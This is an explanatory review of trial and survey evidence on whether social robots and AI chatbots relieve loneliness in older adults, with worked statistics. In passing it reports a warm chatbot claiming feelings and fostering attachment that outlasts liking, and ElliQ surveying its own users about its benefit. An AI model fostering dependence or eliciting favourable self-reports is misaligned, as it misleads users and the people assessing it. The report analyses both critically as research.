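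*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot four feet tall that, unlike AIBO and Paro, can hold a conversation. Pepper talked with residents of care homes in England and Japan without a human operator. Its software used stored knowledge of English, Indian or Japanese culture to choose topics, and adjusted them to each resident's answers. Twelve residents received this version for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Eleven received a version that had no information about their cultural background, and ten had their usual care.

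The researchers used an eight-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, scored from 8 to 32. Average scores fell from 14.9 to 14.3 with the full version of the robot and from 18.8 to 17.2 with the limited one, and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 under usual care. None of these changes was statistically significant. By chance, the limited-version group also began 3.9 points lonelier than the full-version group, a gap more than twice the largest change in any group. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

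Papadopoulos and colleagues found a significant difference in emotional wellbeing, but mostly because the usual-care group got worse. On a scale of 0 to 100, that group's average fell from 83 to 68, while the average for everyone with a robot rose from 79 to 82. The researchers acknowledge that some residents may have felt worse because they had wanted a robot and saw others receive one. They also compared the groups on a dozen outcomes, so one significant result is weak evidence.

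The volunteers may not have been typical either. The researchers invited 99 residents and 45 agreed to take part. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. Yang and colleagues suggest that trials such as this one were too short for a relationship to form, which is plausible here because the robot visited only six times.

### What happens when reviewers pool the trials

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026), the latest meta-analysis of loneliness, includes eight randomized trials with 611 participants. Only three of the trials, with 190 participants in total, measured loneliness. One was the Pepper trial. Another, in Taiwan, gave people with mild dementia a weekly group session with Paro for six weeks. In the third, Americans with an average age of 79 used a voice assistant at least twice a day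 for 12 weeks.

Gou and colleagues pooled three trials and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. If the standard deviation is 10 points on the UCLA loneliness scale, that range runs from 26 points less lonely to 12 points more. The interval is wide partly because the trials' results differed greatly, with an estimated 89% of the variation between them due to something other than chance. Gou and colleagues also used a cautious method that, with only three trials, multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96.

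Gou and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support a significant effect on loneliness, and rate its certainty as low. They suggest that a few weeks of conversation with a machine cannot make up for bereavement or a shrinking circle of friends, and that older people may notice the lack of real give and take. Both explanations are reasonable, but the trials have not established that these conversations fail to reduce loneliness, because the interval is compatible with a large benefit as well as with none.

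Results for depression are a little clearer. Gou and colleagues pooled seven trials and found a small reduction in symptoms, of 0.25 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from programmes of mental exercises, which reduced symptoms by 0.40. Systems designed for companionship reduced them by only 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Kim and Jeon also pooled seven trials of depression, but the average benefit of 0.20 was not statistically significant. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use of care robots. Loneliness was not among the seven outcomes they chose to pool.

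Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report much more positive results. They combined 19 studies of social robots and voice assistants, with 1,083 participants, and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations. However, 11 of the studies had no comparison group, so they cannot rule out other causes, such as the arrival of spring or a new hearing aid. The other eight showed a larger reduction, of 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take as a sign that more rigorous methods capture the true effect better. The setting could equally explain the difference. Seven of the eight took place in care homes, hospitals or other institutions, compared with six of the 11 without a comparison group, and Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger reductions in institutions.

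They also found signs that small studies with disappointing results are missing from the literature. They argue that a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, so few studies should show an increase. But even if robots never cause loneliness, some small studies should by chance find little or no effect, or a slight increase in loneliness. If researchers or journals leave those results unpublished, the average of the published studies overstates the benefit.

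Robot animals may also work differently from machines that talk. The meta-analysis *Digital bridges to social connection* reports a large reduction in loneliness for robot pets (1.17 standard deviations) and almost none for conversational robots (0.08). Each figure rests on two trials, and one of the conversational trials was with younger people who had mental health problems. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, who included more studies, but weaker ones, found no significant difference between types of robot. Much of the favourable evidence comes from robot animals in care homes, so it is a poor guide to how a talking companion would affect Mrs Hall at home.

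### A talking robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) studied people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The researchers recruited them with flyers that offered daily conversation with a robot and did not emphasise loneliness. Seventy-three volunteers scored at least 6 on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. The researchers randomized 36 of them to four weeks with a robot and 37 to a comparison group. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. The remaining 68 had an average age of 82, and 64 were women.

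The robot was BOCCO emo, a humanoid made by the Japanese company Yukai Engineering. It gave greetings, quizzes and reminders about meals and medicines automatically, but when a participant spoke to it, it sent the recording to trained human operators, who worked in shifts at all hours. An operator wrote a sympathetic reply, and the robot spoke it aloud. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, or about 150 over the four weeks.

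The trial therefore tested human contact through a device, not AI conversation. Murayama and Takase expect the result to apply to automated robots too, because their participants described many of the same experiences as users of such robots in other studies. But they also report that participants found the conversations more authentic because people had written the replies, and suggest that this may have helped to relieve loneliness. If it did, the same words from a language model might help less. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same robot and randomizing whether an operator or a language model writes the replies.

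After four weeks, loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale had fallen by an average of 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 points in the comparison group, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Psychological wellbeing, scored from 0 to 25, improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group. Depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed did not change significantly.

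The comparison group received no service during the four weeks, though the researchers offered them the robot afterwards. The 3.1 points therefore include any benefit from novelty, the quizzes and reminders, and a visit from someone who installed the robot and taught participants to use it. The same company's staff handed out the questionnaires when they set up and collected the robot. Participants filled these in by themselves, and the researchers asked them to be honest, but someone who had enjoyed the service might still have wanted to show appreciation.

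The researchers also excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments, so the trial provides no evidence about people with dementia, who may have the most trouble understanding who is speaking through the robot. It also provides little evidence about men, because only four of the 68 people who finished were men.

### Did participants see more of other people?

Murayama and Takase asked how often participants met or telephoned friends, neighbours and relatives. The robot group averaged 36.6 contacts a month at the start and 36.8 at the end, and the comparison group hardly changed either. This seems to fit the complement hypothesis.

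The confidence interval runs from 7.6 fewer contacts a month to 7.8 more, so the robot could have reduced or increased people's contacts by about a fifth without the trial detecting it. The result is not compatible with a halving of contact, as in Mrs Hall's substitution column. But four weeks is too short for relatives to settle into new habits or for a council to cut its home help.

The count of contact with friends and family also left out the robot's operators. Participants had about 150 exchanges with the robot, and in many of them a person wrote the robot's side. If exchanges with operators count as human contact, the robot group had much more of it than before, though with strangers who worked in rotation.

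Some participants did say the robot helped them connect with people they knew. One 84-year-old woman introduced it to her friends, and it became a topic of conversation. Another, aged 89, was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren through it. Only five of the 42 comments the researchers classified were of this kind. Seventeen were about emotional support, such as the robot's daily conversations after the death of a husband.

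### How large is a fall of 3.1 points?

A fall of 3.1 points would take Mrs Hall from 48 to about 45, and AARP would still count her as lonely.

Dividing the result, 3.1, by the standard deviation makes it comparable with other trials. Murayama and Takase assumed a standard deviation of 10 when they planned the trial, which gives an effect of 0.31. The actual standard deviation at the start was about 11.2 for the two groups combined, which gives 0.28. Both effects are small by the usual convention (0.2 to 0.5).

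The observed difference was also less than half the size the researchers had planned for. They took 7 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, as a meaningful difference, based on Robinson and colleagues' trial of Paro, and calculated that 72 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting it. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 5.9, is below 7.

A trial planned around 7 points could still detect 3.1 because the researchers analysed changes. Loneliness scores differ greatly from one person to another, but most people's scores moved little in four weeks. The standard deviation of the changes was 6.3 in the robot group and 4.7 in the comparison group. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

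√(6.3² ÷ 34 + 4.7² ÷ 34) ≈ 1.35 points

The difference of 3.1 points is 2.3 times this standard error, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Dividing the difference by the spread of changes gives an effect size of about 0.56, which sounds much more impressive but is the same result. Effect sizes from different trials are comparable only when researchers have divided by the same kind of spread.

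Murayama and Takase suggest that the effect was smaller than Paro's because Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions, or because the participants lived at home. The participants may also have had less room to improve, since the robot group's average loneliness score at the start was 41.2, already below AARP's threshold of 44.

Gou and colleagues did not include this trial in their meta-analysis, possibly because they required interventions to use AI. Including it would have given a better estimate of what a robot with operators can do, but would have made it harder to tell whether AI conversation reduces loneliness.

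### Telephone calls from young people

If people write the robot's replies, they could telephone instead. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, tested telephone calls in the summer of 2020 with 240 clients of Meals on Wheels Central Texas, a charity that delivers food to people who have difficulty leaving home. The clients' average age was 69, and more than half lived alone. The researchers randomly assigned 120 to four weeks of calls and 120 to no calls.

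The callers were 16 people aged 17 to 23, almost all students. They had about two hours of training and no script. Their task was to listen and ask questions about whatever the client brought up. Each caller had six to nine clients and rang them on five days in the first week, aiming to keep each call under ten minutes. After that, clients chose to have two to five calls a week, and 58% stayed with five.

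On the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, scores fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not. The final difference was 1.1 points, or 0.48 standard deviations. Depression and anxiety also fell by about a third of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group. On the De Jong Gierveld loneliness scale, the difference was 0.17 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the UCLA questions are more about feelings and the De Jong questions more about thoughts, and that the calls mainly changed how people felt.

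| | Robot with operators | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Murayama and Takase | Kahlon and colleagues |
| People randomized | 73 | 240 |
| Average age | 82 | 69 |
| Human part | Operators wrote replies for the robot to speak | Young people talked directly |
| Length | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Comparison group | No service | No calls |
| Loneliness scale | 20 questions (20–80) | 3 questions (3–9) |
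| Difference in points | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.59 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The calls had the larger estimated effect, but the intervals overlap so much that the two may be equally effective. The Texans were also younger and took part during a pandemic that had cut many of them off from company. Neither trial had an active control, so both may overstate the benefit of the conversation itself. Kahlon and colleagues could not tell whether clients had benefited from the callers' empathy or simply from receiving calls, though they cite earlier research in which a weekly check-in call had no effect.

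The calls were also cheap. Each caller received $200 at the end, or about $27 per client, not counting the cost of the researchers and staff who ran the programme. The young people also referred 34 concerns, about matters such as safety, food or money, to Meals on Wheels staff. But not everyone wanted the calls. Thirteen people in the group receiving calls did not complete the study, against one in the comparison group, and seven of the thirteen gave up after one or two calls. The researchers did not follow clients after the four weeks, so they do not know how long the benefit lasted.

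In a much longer Spanish trial, Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues randomized 119 people aged 65 and over to either a weekly half-hour call for nine months or standard care (*Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, 2025). The callers were nursing students with 25 hours of training and a structured script. Loneliness was measured over 12 months, ending three months after the calls stopped, and it improved significantly more in the group that received calls. Hernández-López and colleagues acknowledge that some other telephone programmes have shown no benefit.

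A care service choosing a talking companion could therefore consider paying people to telephone clients instead, since the randomized evidence for such calls is at least as good. An automated companion is easier to provide at three in the morning or to hundreds of thousands of clients, which is a sensible reason to want one. To find out whether it relieves loneliness as well as calls from people do, researchers would need to randomize older people between the two.

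### Four trials that could fill the gaps

Researchers have registered at least four more trials from which care services could learn about automated companions, but none of the four registry entries gives results.

| Trial | Companion | Participants | Length of use | Comparison group | Status or planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University | AI telephone calls twice a week | 400 enrolled | 12 weeks | Usual care | March 2026 |
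| Peking University, in rural Jiangsu | Generative AI companion, daily | 400 planned | 6 months | No AI companion | June 2026 |
| Fuzhou, China | LOVOT robot twice a week | 90 listed, 100 planned | 8 weeks | Visits from health professionals | April 2026 |
| Baycrest, in Toronto and San Francisco | ElliQ robot | 54 listed, 100 planned | 8 weeks | Waiting list | Completed |

The Korean trial is the most direct test of check-in calls that use a language model. According to ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), each call asks one to three questions about topics such as meals, sleep, medicines or mood. People may talk about other things, but the AI has instructions to steer them back to health and wellbeing, which may make the calls less companionable than those in Texas. Both groups keep their usual care, which includes home visits and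 telephone checks from care staff. The researchers are also measuring staff workload and burnout, but the listed outcomes do not include the number of visits. A fall in loneliness could therefore hide a loss of human contact, as it did for Mrs Hall. The researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

*AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* (Huang, Qie and Sun, 2025) describes a trial planned in Jiangsu that would randomize whole villages instead of individuals. Neighbours share news and telephones, so if individuals were randomized, people without a companion could easily try a friend's. Randomizing villages also lets the researchers look for effects on people other than the users. Participants would have at least one free conversation a day for six months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. The entry does not give the number of villages. That number affects how much the trial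 can show, because people in the same village tend to resemble one another.

The Fuzhou trial has the best comparison group of the four. Health professionals visit people in that group 16 times, for 20 minutes each, to match the robot sessions, according to the copy of the registry entry in Syfrah (2025). The trial uses LOVOT, the cuddly robot from the earlier discussion of ethics, so it tests physical affection more than conversation. It also tests how much it matters what people are told about the robot. In one group, people personalise their LOVOT and a health professional tells them that it remembers them. In another, people get the same robot with no such suggestions. If only the personalised robot reduces loneliness, the benefit may depend on the kind of belief that Sparrow and Sparrow object to.

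The ElliQ trial would show how loneliness changes after people give up the robot. MedPath's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes a plan in which the first group uses the robot for eight weeks, returns it, and answers the loneliness questionnaire again about nine weeks later. The researchers also planned to ask relatives and friends how the robot affected the user's social engagement and way of keeping in touch with others.

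The ElliQ trial is small, however. If changes in participants' scores vary about as much as they did in Tokyo, 54 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over four points. The researchers would probably miss a difference of 3.1 points, which the 100 people originally planned would have been just enough to detect.

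## Experiments and year-long studies of chatbot users of all ages

Most experiments with language-model companions have involved students or adults recruited online, usually with few people over 65. These experiments are larger than the trials with older people, and related surveys follow chatbot users for up to a year. A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while, but most two- to four-week trials found no lasting reduction. In several studies, people who used chatbots heavily or for company were lonelier or less happy than others, though it is hard to establish why.

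### Relief after one conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked participants how lonely they felt just before and after a single session. Some chatted with an AI companion, some chatted with another person, and others watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than the videos. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help. In a later review, De Freitas notes that the other person was a stranger, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend or a daughter.

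People who rate their loneliness twice in one sitting may guess that the researchers hope for an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only at the end, and participants who had used the companion still reported less of it than the others.

They also compared three chatbots: a companion that expressed empathy, an assistant that did not, and a simple program that could do only basic tasks. Conversation quality and feeling heard both helped to explain the relief, but feeling heard mattered more. They define feeling heard as the sense that someone has understood you and listened with attention and respect.

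In a week-long experiment with a control group, an AI companion reduced loneliness throughout. According to De Freitas's review, the benefit did not grow from one session to the next.

### Two to four weeks of daily use

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students in one group each texted a first-year student they did not know. Those in another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. The third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and on day 15.

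Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam had no more effect on loneliness than keeping a journal, although students reported less negative mood after a chat than after a journal entry. Those with a human partner were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may well have helped, since a fellow student can become a friend or introduce other people. But a care service that pairs lonely people could also arrange for them to meet, so any benefit from meeting is partly an advantage of human company and partly a flaw in the comparison.

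In the messages, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to offer empathy in return to a person. This complicates the idea that people mainly need to feel heard. Li suggests that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. If she is right, being heard may be enough to improve someone's mood for an evening, but lasting relief requires a relationship in which they are useful to somebody.

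A longer trial also found no overall benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Word games are a good control because they also provide a daily routine and something to do on a screen. But with about 90 people in each group, comparing final scores gives only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the effect of the operator-assisted robot in Tokyo. Repeated surveys improve those odds somewhat.

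Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers' main measure of this effect ignored its direction, so a participant who thought Replika had helped her friendships could get the same score as one who thought it had harmed them. The results therefore suggest who is most affected, but not whether they benefit.

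In one trial that De Freitas cites, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. However, the trial had no active control.

### A warm chatbot and a cool one

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a much larger trial. They recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All participants used the same language model, but the researchers adjusted its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while the coldest was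 formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five levels of warmth, and to either emotional or political topics.

After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social contact compared with the cool ones (difference 0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Even the upper limit would be about one point on the 20-item UCLA scale. This is strong evidence that making a chatbot warmer does little for loneliness over a month of light use, but weaker evidence about whether chatbots help at all, because both groups used one.

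To address that question, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session and returned about a month later. People who had discussed emotional topics for a month ended with about the same emotional health as those who had done so once. But the researchers did not randomize people between the two trials, so this comparison is less reliable.

In the first session of the month-long trial, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting". About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but were sadder to part from it. A user's reluctance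 to give up a companion is therefore poor evidence that it still benefits her.

### Why relief can be real and still not last

These results are compatible because the studies measure loneliness at different moments. Suppose Mrs Hall talks with a chatbot every evening and rates her loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The invented figures below show two ways her ratings might change over a fortnight.

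| | Day 1, before | Day 1, after | Day 14, before | Day 14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief that fades | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Relief that builds up | 60 | 50 | 45 | 38 |

In both rows, a researcher who visits for one evening sees Mrs Hall's loneliness rating fall by 10 points. Only the "before" ratings show whether her days have become less lonely. The UCLA scale is closer to these ratings, because 15 minutes of relief each evening may not change an answer such as "sometimes". In the first row, the chatbot relieves her loneliness each evening but doesn't make her days less lonely, just as a painkiller eases her bad knee without healing it.

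In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the British Columbia trial, compares chatbots to a snack that is worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She worries that people may let the snack replace better food.

Novelty, the comparison activity and the amount of use may also help explain the difference in results. Novelty wears off, as Kirk and colleagues found, and a journal or a word game is a tougher comparison than doing nothing. Five or ten minutes a day is also far less than the ten hours a week that Mrs Hall spent with her robot in the earlier example. The trials do not show whether several hours of relief a day would make someone less lonely overall, or whether so much use would start to displace contact with people.

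### Heavy users are lonelier, but why?

A trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers some evidence on heavier use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject).

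On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study cannot show whether it caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes. The voice versions led to slightly less loneliness than text after the researchers adjusted for time spent using the chatbot, which is relevant to robots and telephone companions. This advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

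Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was nearly 28. At the end of the study, those who talked longer were lonelier, socialized less with people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The associations with loneliness and socializing were small.

The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so they cannot say that longer conversations caused the loneliness. A hypothetical participant, Mrs Hall, loses her weekly coffee with a neighbour who moves away in the second week. She feels lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for longer in the evenings. By the end she is a heavy user who is lonelier and sees fewer people than when she began, but the chatbot caused neither change. Adjusting for her starting score does not solve this, because the researchers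 recorded it before the neighbour left.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Those with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who used it this way had lower wellbeing. The survey questioned people only once, so this could mean that companions make people unhappy or that unhappy people look for companions. But more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, so the reason for using a chatbot may matter more than the time spent on it.

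### What repeated surveys add

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by surveying the same people several times. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, people who are lonelier in January should use chatbots more in May. If chatbots make people lonely, people who use them more in January should be lonelier in May. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would each increase the other.

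Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested these predictions over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the study had 2,149 participants, half in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. There were four surveys, four months apart, and 979 people answered all of them. In any one survey, 26–30% of participants had recently used a chatbot socially, for example for regular conversation or for advice on life decisions.

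People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. However, the surveys measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

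The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, but a result that appears on only one of two measures could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

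Chatbot use can come before isolation without causing it. Suppose Mrs Hall's eyesight is slowly failing. In January she stops reading and talks to a chatbot instead, and by May she can no longer get to the lunch club alone. Her eyesight caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn did ask about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. These events often change a 40-year-old's social life, but they don't include gradual losses like those of Mrs Hall, who is 79.

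De Freitas criticizes both this study and Fang and colleagues' trial for having no comparison group without AI. The criticism fits the trial better, because at least 70% of participants in Folk and Dunn's surveys were not using chatbots socially at any one time and could be compared with those who were. However, Folk and Dunn's study did not randomly assign participants to groups.

A second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers consider this consistent with chatbots replacing time with people. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so the study cannot show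 whether chatbot involvement came before the reduced contact. Involvement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The loss of 63% of participants also adds doubt, although the researchers adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who did not.

### Taking AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by asking existing users to stop. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the common services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

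Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That is about one point on the 20-item UCLA scale, which would take Mrs Hall from 48 to 47. The same group reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person interaction, and the gap in daily social contacts widened over the fortnight. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

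These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. This suggests that AI can also replace human contact when users feel no affection for it. If Mrs Hall asks her robot how to bleed a radiator, she has one less reason to ring Ruth, and that call might have lasted half an hour.

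The experiment has weaknesses, which matter more because the effect is small. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel more sociable. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, and the dropouts in the two groups may have differed. Only 214 of the 306 both finished and kept to the rules. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described improvements, but just as many reported little or no change.

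AI can also lead people towards a conversation. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half rehearsed it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation. Design may explain why this result differs from the radiator example, in which the AI supplied an answer that a person could have given rather than helping the user to approach someone.

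### Do the results apply to older people?

Few of the participants were old. The ages are clearest in the studies below.

| Study | People | Length | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | First-year students |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | 18 to 72, average 34 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Average 40 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 18 and over, matched to the census |
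| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | Average 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 439 at follow-up | 12 months | 18 to 66, average 29 |

If ages in Fang and colleagues' trial followed a bell curve, about 15 of the 981 participants were over 65. Kirk and colleagues' sample should include many more older people, but they do not report separate effects for this age group in their main results.

The studies' findings on age give little guidance. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants were slightly more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end, but the trial had so few people over 65 that this largely compares people in their fifties with people in their twenties and thirties. Among the Character.AI users, older participants were somewhat more involved with their chatbots a year later, but no one who returned was over 66. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, the odds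 of having used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year fell by about 2% with each year of age. If that rate holds across the whole range, a 75-year-old's odds are less than half those of a 35-year-old. Older people who already use chatbots for company are therefore unusual, and results from surveys of them may not apply well to someone whose council sends her a robot.

The strongest reason to expect more benefit in later life is that many older people have fewer alternatives. An evening with Sam may take a first-year student away from the thousands of possible friends around her, whereas a housebound man of 85 may have nobody else to talk to. Dunn suggests that companions could be valuable for more isolated people such as the elderly, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's article, researchers do not yet know whether chatbots help severely lonely people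 of any age.

Immobility also limits what people can do with the time they save by not using AI. The participants who gave up ChatGPT could ask a colleague or go out with friends. A person who cannot manage the stairs would have to phone someone or wait for a visitor, so taking away her AI companion might leave her spending more time in silence.

On the other hand, each lost contact matters more in a small network, and losing a tenth of one's social contact is harder to repair at 80 than at 20. A student who neglects one friend has others and will meet more next term. If Mrs Hall lets her weekly coffee lapse, she loses one of her few regular contacts, and at 79 she may not find another neighbour to meet.

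Bereavement could make a companion chatbot more helpful or less. A widow who used to talk to her husband at breakfast may be glad of any voice in the house then, and even relief that fades by lunchtime would spare her the worst hour of the day. But if she misses looking after him, a companion that needs nothing from her has the shortcoming Li saw in Sam. The British Columbia result suggests offering her someone to phone who would be glad of the call.

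## What public programmes report about their users

Public agencies that give AI companions to older people report much larger benefits than randomized trials have found. In August 2023, the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, the Israeli maker of the tabletop robot ElliQ, announced the best-known figure, "a 95% reduction in loneliness" among users. Other states have since tried the robot, and in March 2026 Washington State agreed to pay for it through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

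### Where New York's 95% comes from

The announcement *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics, 2023) does not say how many people answered or what they were asked. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at 107, all of whom had had the robot for at least 30 days. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 New Yorkers had received one of the state's planned 834 robots by late September 2023. The 95% figure therefore covers at most just over a third of recipients, though some of the others had probably not had the robot for long.

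The 95% figure almost certainly means that 95% of the 107 people, or about 102, reported feeling less lonely. A 95% reduction in score is impossible on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which starts at 20, because it would take Mrs Hall from 48 points to 2.4. Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) credits the company with the finding that 95% of programme participants "reported decreased loneliness". If those 102 people each felt only very slightly less lonely, the group's average loneliness would hardly have changed.

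Broadbent and colleagues explain that the robot, ElliQ, asked its owners the survey questions itself, after at least 30 days of use. They say the programmes chose a seven-question form, the CoBot-I-7, because older people found it short and easy. They do not report the 107 New Yorkers' answers separately, but some of the 107 were in the larger group that took this survey.

Having the robot itself question users encourages them to answer favourably. Suppose Mrs Hall's robot asks whether she feels less lonely with it around. The state gave it to her free, she has grown fond of it, and she may wonder whether she would lose it if she gave a poor answer. Participants in the Tokyo trial at least filled in their questionnaires by themselves.

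New York's pilot also had no comparison group. It began in 2022, when many older people were returning to ordinary social life after the pandemic. Loneliness fell among older Americans in general, according to University of Michigan polls, so some of the 102 participants would probably have become less lonely anyway.

### The wider survey

Broadbent and colleagues also report a larger survey of users in 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied. Of these, 80% said they felt less lonely in the robot's company, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better than before, and 56% said the robot helped them connect with other people.

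The 105 people who did not reply had used their robots on fewer days than those who did, so they probably benefited less. In the worst case, none of them felt less lonely:

80% of 173 ≈ 138 people, and 138 ÷ 278 ≈ 50%

The table gives the same calculation for the other two answers, along with two milder assumptions about the people who did not reply.

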